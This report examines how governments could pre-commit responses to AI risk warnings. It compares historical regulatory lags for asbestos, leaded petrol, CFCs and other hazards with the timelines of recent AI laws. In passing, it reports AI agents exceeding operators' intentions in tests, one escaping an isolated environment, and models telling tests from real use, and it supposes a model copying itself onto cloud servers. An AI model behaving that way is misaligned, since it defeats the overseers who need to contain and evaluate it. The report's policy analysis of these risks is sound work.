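# How governments can decide in advance what to do about AI risk warnings, and how fast they can act

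## What does it mean to decide in advance how to respond to an AI warning?

Before a danger from advanced artificial intelligence appears, governments can decide what evidence would move them to act, what they would do, and which minister or agency would do it. Defence planners, financial supervisors and Dutch flood engineers already plan in a similar way, watching conditions and adapting as they change. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that nobody has yet seriously applied this approach to AI. Deciding in advance could help governments respond faster, which matters because major laws usually take years and the best AI models improve from month to month.

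On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, an upcoming model, met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's own rulebook, the Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had given preliminary evidence that this might happen.

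Suppose a British minister read the September announcement. OpenAI's framework required the company to strengthen its safeguards, but it didn't set out what she should do. She might want government experts to examine the model, but the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests such models, has no legal power to make a company share one and depends on goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). She might want to delay the release, but would first have to find out which law, if any, allowed it. She might ask Parliament for a new law and wait. Or she might conclude that the company was dealing with the problem adequately. None of these options is obviously wrong, and she would be choosing among them as the release approached.

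### The terms

A **warning indicator** is something observable that bears on whether an AI danger is real or near, such as Astra's results on hacking tests, an accident, or a sudden rise in attacks. A **threshold** is the value at which an indicator counts as a warning. For Astra's results, it is the line that OpenAI drew and labelled "Critical". A **trigger** is a condition, stated in advance, that starts a specified response when it is met. A **pre-committed response** is a measure that a government has decided on, and has to some degree bound itself to take, before the trigger is met.

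Thresholds and triggers are easy to confuse. The Critical level was a trigger for OpenAI because the company had attached safeguards to it, but for the minister it was only a threshold, and one set by OpenAI. A promise to apply stated safeguards if a model shows a stated capability is called an if-then commitment. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have triggers, but *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes these too as internal mechanisms.

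To turn the threshold into a trigger for state action, a government would have to write a rule like this: if a developer's tests put a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) at the Critical level, the developer must delay its release for 30 days while the Institute examines it. Official language is often vaguer. In October, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary", in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). This is a statement of intent rather than a pre-committed response, because it doesn't specify the condition or the law.

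The choice of indicator also affects how early a warning can come. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes when a model demonstrates a capability from when it is deployed and when it affects society, and recommends that governments base security policy on the demonstration. Governments would then need access to models before release, which the British minister could not compel.

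### The evidence dilemma

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" about when to act. AI systems become more capable quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early, on limited evidence, may adopt ineffective or harmful measures and then be stuck with them, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed in the meantime.

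A measure chosen early can become less useful, as happened with rules about computing power. Some governments decided which models needed closer risk management by how much computation was used to train them. Developers then found that they could also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when answering, so training computation became a worse guide to what a model could do.

Waiting also carries risks, because seemingly reassuring evidence may be out of date. Bengio and colleagues used material from before December 2025 and judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, where an AI system acts outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. By September 2026, Narayan (2026) had told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* about AI agents that exceeded their operators' intentions during tests, including one that broke out of an isolated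 environment. He thought existing good practice would almost certainly have prevented the incidents, so they do little to refute the earlier judgement. But a policymaker relying on Bengio and colleagues' report in February could not have considered them.

The delay is partly due to missing information. Researchers cannot reliably predict a model's behaviour from its training, some models now distinguish tests from real use, and developers keep much of the relevant information to themselves for commercial reasons. Bengio and colleagues also list obstacles that remain even when the evidence is available, including competition between companies and between countries, and slow legislatures. Deciding in advance helps mostly with the slowness of legislatures. It can shorten the time between a test result and a response, but it doesn't make the test more accurate.

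The British government faced this dilemma in November, when the AI Security Institute wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. The institute said it believed, but remained "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quoted the letter. A government would have to set such a letter aside if it insisted on certainty, but it would act often if it responded to every one.

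### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

Much of this is older than AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that a new technology is easiest to control early on, when people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time they know, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Companies, jobs and habits have formed around the technology, and people who benefit from it resist change.

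This problem is unusually acute for open-weight AI models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. A developer can withhold such a model before release, but nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

Technology can clearly be controlled, although Collingridge's dilemma, taken literally, implies that it can't. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds considerable success. Governments did well when a new technology caused a familiar kind of harm, such as pollution from a new type of engine. They also did well with nuclear power and airliners, where engineers could build several layers of protection into a fairly small number of facilities or into standard designs. Regulation often came late but then caught up, as it did with car pollution.

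As the article notes, that pattern counts as success only if the damage in the meantime is reversible. The article also lists kinds of technology that governments have found hard to manage, including "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". General-purpose AI fits that description well once it is in wide use. Developing frontier models looks more like the nuclear case, because only a few companies do it. If so, governments can intervene more easily before release.

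The **pacing problem** is the narrower idea that technology changes faster than law and institutions adapt, so the gap between them grows. It differs from Collingridge's dilemma because a parliament that could pass laws overnight would have no pacing problem, but in a technology's early years it still wouldn't know what the laws should contain. Technology Liberation Front (2018), a technology-policy blog, nevertheless treats the dilemma as in a sense a restatement of the pacing problem.

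*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) compares delays of 435 to 664 days for three AI-related provisions in US federal legislation with the fewer than 100 days between the launches of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. This comparison is a little unfair to legislators because one of the provisions concerned AI training for procurement staff, which is rarely urgent, and GPT-5.1 was, judging by its version number, a modest update.

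Capability is a better measure of AI progress than version numbers. Narayan told Parliament that the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, has warned that legislation might take another 24 months after a model crosses a danger line. At that rate of doubling, models would be completing tasks about 28 times as long by the time the law passed. The trend could slow, although Narayan added that most recent models were ahead of it.

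### Where the time goes

A figure like 24 months combines delays that have different causes. **Reporting lag** is the time from an event to when the government learns of it. **Decision lag** is the time from when a warning is recognised to when a binding measure is adopted. **Implementation lag** is the time from adoption to when the measure takes effect.

```
Event
  |   reporting lag
Government learns of the event
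  |   (assessment)
Government recognises a warning
  |   decision lag
Government adopts a binding measure
  |   implementation lag
Measure takes effect
```

The period marked "assessment" is the time officials spend arguing over whether what they have heard amounts to a warning. Setting a threshold in advance ought to shorten it, though Mengesha and colleagues note that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can itself block joint action, as it has in climate negotiations.

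It also matters what counts as the end of the delay. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) is about robots and employment and divides the delays somewhat differently, but it proposes a usefully strict rule that public statements and preliminary consultations do not end the lag. After the Institute's letter, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI and called for an international compact during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Neither step binds an AI company to anything. The leaders' summit is in November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for it.

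Four tools move some of this work to before the event.

| Tool | Delay that it shortens | What remains to do |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional legislation: a law passed now whose duties or powers begin only when a stated condition comes true | Decision lag, since the legislature has already voted; also implementation lag, if regulators and companies prepare while they wait | Someone must establish that the condition holds |
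| Emergency power: legal authority to act at once, without the usual procedure, for a limited time | Decision lag, and often implementation lag | Officials must choose the measure, and replace it before the power lapses |
| Contingency plan: a prepared and rehearsed statement of who does what in a given kind of emergency | Implementation lag, and the part of decision lag that goes on working out who is in charge | The plan creates no legal powers |
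| Prior international agreement: states settle a joint response before a crisis | Decision lag for joint action; reporting lag too, if members must notify one another | Each state needs powers at home to carry out its part |

These tools help least with reporting lag. Shortening it requires duties to report, such as the 24-hour deadline for serious cyberattacks in Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had not yet passed at the end of November.

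The tools also depend on each other. Mengesha and colleagues imagine an unreleased frontier model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Someone has to detect it, an agency has to be responsible for responding and know whom to consult, and the law has to let that agency order a shutdown. A contingency plan could assign every task and still leave the agency without the legal authority to order the shutdown. An emergency power would supply that authority but none of the other requirements.

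Legislators who write a conditional law still have to decide what to do, but they decide earlier, when they understand the technology less, which is Collingridge's difficulty again. Deciding early saves time but makes it more likely that the condition or the response will be wrong.

### Regulate now, prepare, or leave it to the market

How much of this is worth doing depends on something that nobody can yet measure, the time between the event that first gives warning and the harm itself. Call it *W*. A government acts in time only if

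reporting lag + assessment + decision lag + implementation lag < *W*.

A good part of the disagreement over AI policy makes sense as disagreement about *W*.

People who want regulation now tend to suspect that *W* is very short, or that the first unmistakable evidence would be the catastrophe itself. They appeal to the precautionary principle, which says governments should act against a possible disaster without waiting for scientific certainty. For AI, that could mean compulsory testing before release or a moratorium on some kinds of research. They can also point to how companies behave. Transformer cites reports of rushed safety testing at OpenAI and expects companies to ignore promises that nobody enforces. Winter and Bullock reply in *Radical Optionality* that heavy rules may push development into countries with less oversight, and that the principle gives little guidance on what to regulate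 because it starts from ignorance of the risk. This reply seems right about sweeping restrictions but is weaker against modest ones, since governments can require companies to report accidents without a theory of how a catastrophe would unfold.

People who favor relying on existing law and the market point out that AI companies already answer to tort, contract and criminal law, and that a company whose model caused a disaster would lose its reputation and invite regulation. They add that bad rules can outlast the reasons for them. This position is easier to defend if *W* is long or if society can repair the harm afterwards. It is harder to defend for harms that fall on third parties, where the company does not bear the full cost, and for harms that a court cannot easily trace to one developer's design choices. Compensation also does little when a harm is too large for anyone to pay for.

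Winter and Bullock defend a middle position, in which governments prepare now and regulate when evidence shows the need. In effect, they expect a warning to leave some time to act, but less than ordinary lawmaking takes. They want governments to build expert institutions, obtain information from developers, protect whistleblowers and write legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They say this would burden companies only negligibly and that taxpayers would bear the cost, which is hard to reconcile with their proposal for mandatory government testing of models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives similar advice based on a more alarming scenario. It argues that if AI systems took over AI research and progress sped up sharply, governments would have less time to adapt, so they should speed up their procedures and keep emergency plans ready.

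Much of this seems similar to the remedies Collingridge proposed, which included keeping options open and favouring decisions that people can later correct. Genus and Stirling complain that writers who cite his dilemma pay too little attention to these remedies.

In practice the positions overlap. Transformer's article proposes that governments require companies to adopt if-then commitments and keep them, without dictating their content. This is both light regulation and preparation. A conditional law is even harder to classify, since it may change nothing for years and then impose strict duties within a day.

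Governments can also prepare for the wrong danger. Mengesha and colleagues note that an influenza pandemic was at the top of the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and that the plans did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. They therefore recommend that governments build abilities that are useful across many scenarios. This is sensible, but it doesn't answer the objection that advocates of immediate regulation are most likely to raise, which is that a government can have its powers and plans ready and still decline to use them.

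## How long have governments taken to regulate earlier technological hazards?

Governments have taken anywhere from 45 days to most of a century to adopt a binding measure after a warning about a dangerous technology or a new kind of attack. Some of that range reflects real differences between the cases. The rest comes from how people choose the start and end of the delay, since most hazards have several possible dates for each.

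### How to measure the lag

How long a government took to regulate a hazard depends on when the count starts and ends. The count can start with the first credible warning, with agreement among experts, or with harm that the public can see. It can end when the government adopts a measure, when the measure takes effect, or when inspectors begin to enforce it. The choice makes a large difference for asbestos, a fibrous mineral once common in insulation and fireproofing.

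In the European Environment Agency's collection of case studies, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), David Gee and Morris Greenberg trace British warnings about asbestos back to 1898, when Lucy Deane, one of the country's first women factory inspectors, reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. A year later a London doctor saw a patient who said he was the only one still alive of the ten people in his workroom when he started. The doctor told a government inquiry about him in 1906, and nobody checked the claim. By 1918 North American insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

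The British government eventually had 363 asbestos workers examined. The results, published in 1930, showed that 66% of those with at least 20 years in the job had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Rules on factory dust followed in 1931. Researchers later found cancers as well, and by 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that usually kills within a year. Britain revised its dust rules in 1969 and banned all asbestos in 1999.

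| Start of the count | Years to the first dust rules (1931) | Years to the revised rules (1969) | Years to the full ban (1999) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deane's warning (1898) | 33 | 71 | 101 |
| Government health study (1930) | 1 | 39 | 69 |
| Expert agreement on mesothelioma (1964) | – | 5 | 35 |

The British government took anywhere from one year to 101 years to act on asbestos, depending on the warning and the measure chosen. The fairest method is probably to pair each warning with a measure against the same harm. By that method, the government took 33 years to act on asbestosis, from Deane's warning to the dust rules, and 35 years to act on mesothelioma, from expert agreement to the ban. The five years between 1964 and 1969 shouldn't count, because the 1969 rules took no account of cancer.

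Counting only the years until rules were adopted also understates how long effective regulation took. The 1931 rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and the authorities brought just two prosecutions under them up to 1968.

Start dates have the opposite problem, since hindsight can push them back almost indefinitely. The European Environment Agency's chronology for the ozone layer begins in 1907, with laboratory experiments on how chlorine helps break down ozone. By that count, governments took 80 years to protect the ozone layer. But companies did not start making the main chemicals that damaged it until 1930, so a government could hardly have acted on those experiments in 1907. Deane's report was more of a warning, because she named the material, the injury and the people at risk.

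Experts can also take a long time to agree because the hazard keeps changing. Asbestos diseases appear ten to forty years after exposure. When evidence of harm arrived, companies could reply that their factories were now less dusty, and nobody could prove for another few decades that the new conditions were harmful too. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". The same problem arises much faster with AI, since a developer can answer a worrying test result by pointing out that it has already replaced the model.

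Such delays can harm many people. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. According to a Dutch estimate cited by Gee and Greenberg, a ban in 1965, soon after experts had accepted the evidence that asbestos causes mesothelioma, would have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims.

### Ten cases

The table below gives two lags for each case. The first starts at an early warning, and the second starts at visible harm or strong proof. Both end when a government or group of governments adopts a binding measure.

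The dates for asbestos, the drug DES and CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals in older spray cans and refrigerators) come from the European Environment Agency. Those for leaded petrol come from Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chapter in the second volume of the agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). The date of the thalidomide law comes from *Celebrating a Public Health Milestone* by Margaret Hamburg, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The dates for the treaties and the USA PATRIOT Act come from the documents themselves. The starting points for weapons are well-known events, and another historian might choose different ones.

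| Hazard | Early warning | Visible harm or strong proof | Binding measure adopted | Lag from early warning | Lag from harm or proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism, US | World Trade Center bombing, February 1993 | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | USA PATRIOT Act, 26 October 2001 | 8.7 years | 45 days |
| DES in pregnancy, US | Cancers in laboratory animals, 1938 | Study of young women with a rare cancer, 1971 | FDA withdraws approval, November 1971 | 33 years | 7 months |
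| Thalidomide, US | FDA reviewer doubts the safety data, 1960 | Withdrawal in West Germany, November 1961 | Drug Amendments, 10 October 1962 | About 2 years | 11 months |
| Asbestos, UK | Deane's report, 1898 | Government health study, 1930 | Dust rules, 1931 (full ban in force 1999) | 33 years | 1 year |
| CFCs, worldwide | Theory of ozone destruction, 1974 | Ozone hole reported, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, 16 September 1987 (in force 1 January 1989) | 13 years | 2.3 years |
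| Nuclear weapons | Franck Report by US scientists, June 1945 | Hiroshima, August 1945 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1 July 1968 (in force 1970) | 23 years | 23 years |
| Biological weapons | Geneva Protocol bans their use, 1925 | Japanese attacks on Chinese cities, 1940 | Biological Weapons Convention, 10 April 1972 (in force 1975) | 47 years | 31 years |
| Leaded petrol, US | Chemist's letter to health officials, 1922 | Deaths of factory workers, October 1924 | Limits on lead, 6 December 1973 (phase-out complete 1995) | 51 years | 49 years |
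| Chemical weapons | Hague declaration on gas shells, 1899 | Gas attack at Ypres, April 1915 | Chemical Weapons Convention, 13 January 1993 (in force 1997) | 93 years | 78 years |
| Autonomous weapons | UN expert calls for a moratorium, April 2013 | No agreed case | None by December 2026 | Over 13 years so far | – |

The PATRIOT Act is included because it is the standard example of a fast law, although terrorism is not a technology. The usual figure of 45 days is counted from the September 11 attacks, whereas the usual figures for asbestos are counted from the first complaint by an inspector. Counted from the first attack on the World Trade Center, in 1993, the PATRIOT Act took almost nine years. Some of the contrast between fast and slow cases therefore comes from the choice of starting date.

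Five of the nine measures came within two and a half years of visible harm or strong proof, and the other four took more than twenty. With so few cases, this split could be chance, and asbestos is in the faster group only because the first rules required so little. Still, the split fits the idea that governments can act for a short period after a shock, and that a hazard they don't regulate then may go unregulated for decades.

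For weapons, governments often acted both before and after the measure listed in the table. Ten years after the gas attack at Ypres, they agreed in the Geneva Protocol to ban the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but not their possession. They limited nuclear testing in 1963, five years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, and then ran a large secret weapons programme, so the danger continued long after the end of the measured lag.

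Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one, are the case closest to AI. In 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN human rights expert, asked states to pause development of these weapons. That November the parties to a convention on inhumane weapons agreed to discuss them, and first did so in Geneva the following spring. The parties usually decide by consensus, so any military power that objects can block progress. In 2019 they endorsed eleven nonbinding guiding principles.

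### What the table leaves out

These ten cases are famous, mostly because the harm turned out to be real and a government eventually acted. Apart from autonomous weapons, the list omits hazards that no government ever regulated, which makes governments look faster than they are.

*Epistemology of Contaminants of Emerging Concern and Literature Meta-analysis* (Halden, 2014) comes closest to a systematic count. It tracks the number of papers published each year on twelve contaminants, including the pesticide DDT and the solvent trichloroethylene. For the ten contaminants whose annual paper counts had peaked, interest took an average of 14.1 years to rise from obscurity to its peak, with a standard deviation of 3.6 years.

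This average measures scientists' attention, which is only loosely connected with regulation. The US ban on DDT took effect in the same year that papers on it peaked, 1972. Papers on NDMA, a carcinogen that can form when waterworks disinfect drinking water, peaked in 1984, and thirty years later the federal government still had no legal limit for it in drinking water. For trichloroethylene, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent 22 years, from 1989 to 2011, reassessing the health risks before any decision about what to do with the result. Halden also describes the twelve substances as a convenience sample, so the average may not hold for the more than 40,000 that could be of concern.

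A better study would pick hazards without regard to how they turned out. Researchers comparing European and American precaution did this by listing almost 3,000 risks and drawing 100 at random, but they scored only how strict the rules were. Nobody seems to have used this method to measure how long governments took to regulate.

Histories of slow regulation also tend to leave out false alarms. Needleman and Gee note in their chapter that the European Environment Agency itself issued warnings about mobile phones and cancers of the head in 2007, 2009 and 2011. In 2024, a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer. Future histories of slow responses will probably not include mobile phones, but officials in 2007 had no way to know that. The cases of asbestos and lead don't show that governments should act on every early warning, because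 they include only warnings that came true.

### What separates the fast cases from the slow ones

The history of leaded petrol is strong evidence against the idea that governments act quickly when a hazard has visible victims. In October 1924 a worker at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey that made tetraethyl lead, the petrol additive, began to hallucinate and died within days. Four colleagues died over the next five days, and another 35 had severe symptoms. Newspapers printed pictures of men in straitjackets, and New York State banned the sale of leaded petrol.

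The following May, the head of the US Public Health Service called a conference, which ended after less than seven hours. The manufacturer suspended sales while a committee of scientists studied 252 workers for seven months. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might prove harmful. It asked the government to keep investigating, but the government did not. As Needleman and Gee recount, the additive's makers conducted and paid for all the research on it for the next forty years.

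That last point may explain more of the 49 years than anything else. The companies could not have hidden the deaths in 1924, but they could shape what people knew about the risk to ordinary drivers and children. Robert Kehoe, the industry's leading scientist, compared exposed workers with other men in the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that lead in the body was natural and therefore harmless. His account went largely unchallenged until 1965, when the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that people carried hundreds of times more lead than their pre-industrial ancestors. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar lesson from tobacco companies, which drowned out independent research on smoking, but adds that AI companies may not have the same motives.

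Independent doctors had evidence that was hard to miss in the case of DES, a synthetic hormone that American doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages. In 1970 doctors at one Boston hospital reported seven young women with a vaginal cancer that the hospital had never seen in that age group. Within a year they had traced it to DES, which the women's mothers had taken. Fewer than one in a thousand exposed daughters developed the cancer, and if the seven had gone to different hospitals, doctors might not have noticed the pattern. The number of victims seems to have mattered less than whether anyone could identify the cause. Asbestos killed far more people, but the lung cancers it caused were hard to distinguish from those caused by smoking.

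The FDA then needed only seven months, because it could act under existing law without waiting for Congress. This is good evidence for giving agencies powers in advance, but the case also shows how long an agency can go without using them. A proper trial had found in 1953 that DES did not prevent miscarriages, and doctors kept prescribing it for another 18 years.

When a new law was needed, an existing draft helped a great deal. American regulators had kept thalidomide, a sleeping pill that caused severe birth defects, off the market. Global Health NOW describes how Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, distrusted the safety data and asked for more, and the company withdrew its application once the damage was clear. Congress was already considering a drug bill from Senator Estes Kefauver, who was mainly worried about prices. News of Kelsey's role broke in July 1962, and President Kennedy signed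 the law 87 days later. According to the FDA, the near disaster helped pass the bill. The PATRIOT Act, passed after the September 11 attacks, also drew on powers that the Justice Department had sought for years. Neither draft had been enough on its own, so these cases suggest that a draft helps when a shock follows.

Having few producers seems to make regulation easier in some cases and harder in others. Thirteen groups of companies made about three quarters of the world's CFCs, which gave negotiators a manageable number of firms to deal with. But leaded petrol came from even fewer companies, dominated by one with close ties to General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil, and that concentration helped it resist regulation. Britain moved more slowly than Germany in the 1970s, possibly in part because Europe's largest plant for lead additives was in Britain. The history of lead is a reason for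 caution about assuming that frontier AI will be easy to regulate because only a few companies develop it.

Similarly, the mere existence of substitutes did little to change the politics. American government engineers had run more than 2,000 tests on alcohol and petrol engines by 1908. Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist behind leaded petrol, publicly praised alcohol blends in 1921, but in 1925 he and his employer denied that any alternative existed. Some oil refineries were using mineral wool in place of asbestos in the 1940s. A substitute or new product changed the politics when the established companies expected to make money from it.

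General Motors sold its stake in the lead business in 1962. In 1970 it announced that its new cars would have catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases. Lead destroys these converters, so the company then wanted it removed from petrol. The EPA's medical officers pressed for a separate limit based on health, because they feared that lead would return if somebody invented a converter that could tolerate it. The EPA issued that rule in December 1973, and the remaining lead producers fought it in court until 1976. The best-known study linking lead to lower IQ in children was not published until 1979, so regulators acted before they had the strongest evidence, once a powerful industry was on their side.

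Industry support can also mean that a measure requires very little of companies. When a British committee recommended banning blue asbestos in 1979, companies had already withdrawn it. In 1980 European governments froze production capacity for two CFCs when most plants were running well below capacity. A simple count of how long governments took to act would misleadingly record both measures as quick successes.

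In its first volume, the European Environment Agency suggests that a lack of political will delayed action even more than a lack of trusted information. Britain's reversal on leaded petrol supports this. In 1981 the government decided against requiring lead-free petrol. In April 1983 an official commission recommended it, and ministers accepted within half an hour of publication. The science had not changed that much in two years, but a well-funded campaign had made lead a popular issue and a general election was close.

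### The Montreal Protocol

Protecting the ozone layer is the usual example of states responding well to a scientific warning. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs would drift up to this layer, release chlorine and set off a chain reaction that destroyed the ozone.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1977, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. American law required only a "reasonable expectation" of harm for regulation. Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. Such early action was unusual, though biologists had comparably paused some recombinant DNA experiments three years earlier. Most other governments waited. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its members to do research and share information, with controls to follow only if the evidence justified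 them.

Two months later, three British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which they had found through routine measurements begun for purely scientific reasons. NASA's satellites had recorded the same low values, but the agency's software had marked them as suspect. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after the British report. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, called the treaty an application of the precautionary principle. Joe Farman, who was one of the three British scientists and wrote the European Environment Agency's chapter on ozone, thought events had simply overtaken the negotiators. The dates support Farman's view, although the Vienna Convention had already set up negotiations for a protocol, with a target of 1987. Without that groundwork, 28 months would have been very fast for a treaty.

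DuPont, the largest producer, had made something close to an if-then commitment. In a full-page newspaper advertisement in 1975, it promised to stop making the chemicals if "reputable evidence" showed a hazard to health. But it set no threshold for what evidence would qualify, and it left the judgement to itself. DuPont could therefore avoid acting on the promise by denying, as it did until 1986, that such evidence existed.

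The protocol's first version was weak. It required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s and gave poorer countries ten more years. Even after amendments in 1990 and 1992, Farman writes, there was no guarantee that atmospheric chlorine would ever fall back to its late-1970s level. Changes in 1995 were the first to put it on course to do so, some time after 2050. If we count those changes as the first adequate measure, governments took 21 years to act adequately.

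But the members could tighten limits on chemicals already covered without each country ratifying a new treaty. They also agreed to regular scientific reviews, first every four years and later every two, and from 1990 they paid for poorer countries to switch. Producers accepted the phase-out partly because they expected to sell the replacements. Farman regrets this, since the first replacements also damaged the ozone layer, though much less, and members then had to pay to phase those out as well. His criticism seems fair on the chemistry, but a stricter treaty might not have won over the same companies in 1987.

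### Focusing events

The ozone hole is an example of what the political scientist Thomas Birkland calls a focusing event. In *After Disaster* (1997), he defines a focusing event as a sudden and fairly rare event that causes harm, or reveals the possibility of greater harm, to a particular place or group, and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. The definition does not depend on whether a law followed, so the theory could be proved wrong.

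Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States, and found that similar disasters had quite different effects on Congress. Earthquakes strengthened a community of scientists and engineers who already had proposals. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, so attention tended to go to relief and then fade. The oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and Congress passed an oil pollution law in August 1990, after arguing over the subject for well over a decade. A disaster gives people a chance to get a change they already want, but has much less effect where nobody is organised to use it.

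This fits thalidomide and the PATRIOT Act. It also partly explains why governments were slow to regulate asbestos, which killed people one at a time, decades after exposure. The closest thing to a focusing event for asbestos was a 1982 British television documentary about Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old woman dying of mesothelioma after working for a few months in an asbestos plant. Ministers responded by implementing recommendations that an inquiry had made three years earlier.

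Computing is a less encouraging example. In 1988 a student named Robert Morris released a worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, and within a day it compromised between 5% and 10% of all computers on the internet. The incident was sudden and made the newspapers, and experts had been warning about weak security for years. The US Defense Department soon funded a team to coordinate responses to such emergencies, and prosecutors convicted Morris under an existing law. But governments did not require safer design, and Bommasani and colleagues argue that the flaws became locked in as the network grew. They conclude that policymakers should act early, while a technology is still easy to change. The worm seems to have been too mild to make governments do so, since it wasted people's time and money but killed nobody, and the internet was still a small network used mainly by researchers.

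Disasters can prompt fast action, as when states adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents within five months of Chernobyl, but relying on them is unsafe when the first one could be irreversible. For AI, a near miss would be more useful, like thalidomide in the United States, where the public could see the injuries the drug had caused abroad while there was still time to pass a law. Governments cannot control when a near miss happens, but they can have a detailed proposal ready.

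### Fast laws that were poor ones

The PATRIOT Act passed the Senate by 98 votes to 1, and many members of Congress had little time to read it. One section let the government obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation, and intelligence agencies used it to collect records of most Americans' telephone calls. An official privacy board reported in 2014 that it had found no case in which this programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme.

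The thalidomide law has a better reputation, but it was a bill Congress had ready, and it only partly addressed the problem thalidomide had exposed. The FDA already had the power to refuse an unsafe drug, and Kelsey had used it. The main change in 1962 was that companies also had to prove that their drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that this requirement sharply reduced the number of new medicines and did little for patients. Many historians and doctors disagree, and DES, a drug that never worked, is a good argument for their side.

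Governments have also swapped one hazard for another. American refiners replaced the lead in petrol partly with MTBE, which helps petrol burn more cleanly. A 1990 law required such additives in the most polluted cities, and by 1999 California was banning MTBE because it was contaminating groundwater.

Mistakes like these are easier to correct if a law requires someone to review it. Congress had set 16 provisions of the PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005, and in March 2006 it made 14 of them permanent and extended the other two, including the one on business records. The members of the Montreal Protocol had published measurements of the atmosphere when they revised their treaty, but most members of Congress, like the public, did not know how the agencies were using the business records provision. The bulk collection of telephone records became widely known only through a leak in June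 2013.

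## How long do AI laws take, and how much does AI change meanwhile?

The European Union took 1,929 days, a little over five years, to go from proposing an AI law to being able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models. California needed 359 days for its second attempt at a frontier AI law, and Illinois will have needed 332 when its law takes effect in January 2027. By recent estimates, the length of the tasks that AI models can complete doubles roughly every four to five months, so even the two state laws take long enough for it to double two or three times.

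These counts start when someone formally introduces a bill, because that date is easy to establish. They leave out the time between the first warning and the first draft, so they aren't directly comparable with the lags for asbestos or lead.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission published a policy paper on AI in February 2020 and proposed the Act fourteen months later. Once the Commission proposes a law, the Council, where national governments sit, and the elected Parliament each agree on a position and then negotiate a common text.

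| Stage | Ended on | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Council settles its position (proposal made 21 April 2021) | 6 December 2022 | 594 |
| Parliament settles its position | 14 June 2023 | 190 |
| The two negotiate a deal | 9 December 2023 | 178 |
| Legal checks and final votes | 21 May 2024 | 164 |
| Publication and entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 72 |
| Wait until duties for general-purpose models begin | 2 August 2025 | 366 |
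| Wait until the Commission can enforce them | 2 August 2026 | 365 |

Parliament was working during the first stage too. Its committees argued until December 2021 about which of them would lead, and members later proposed more than 3,000 amendments.

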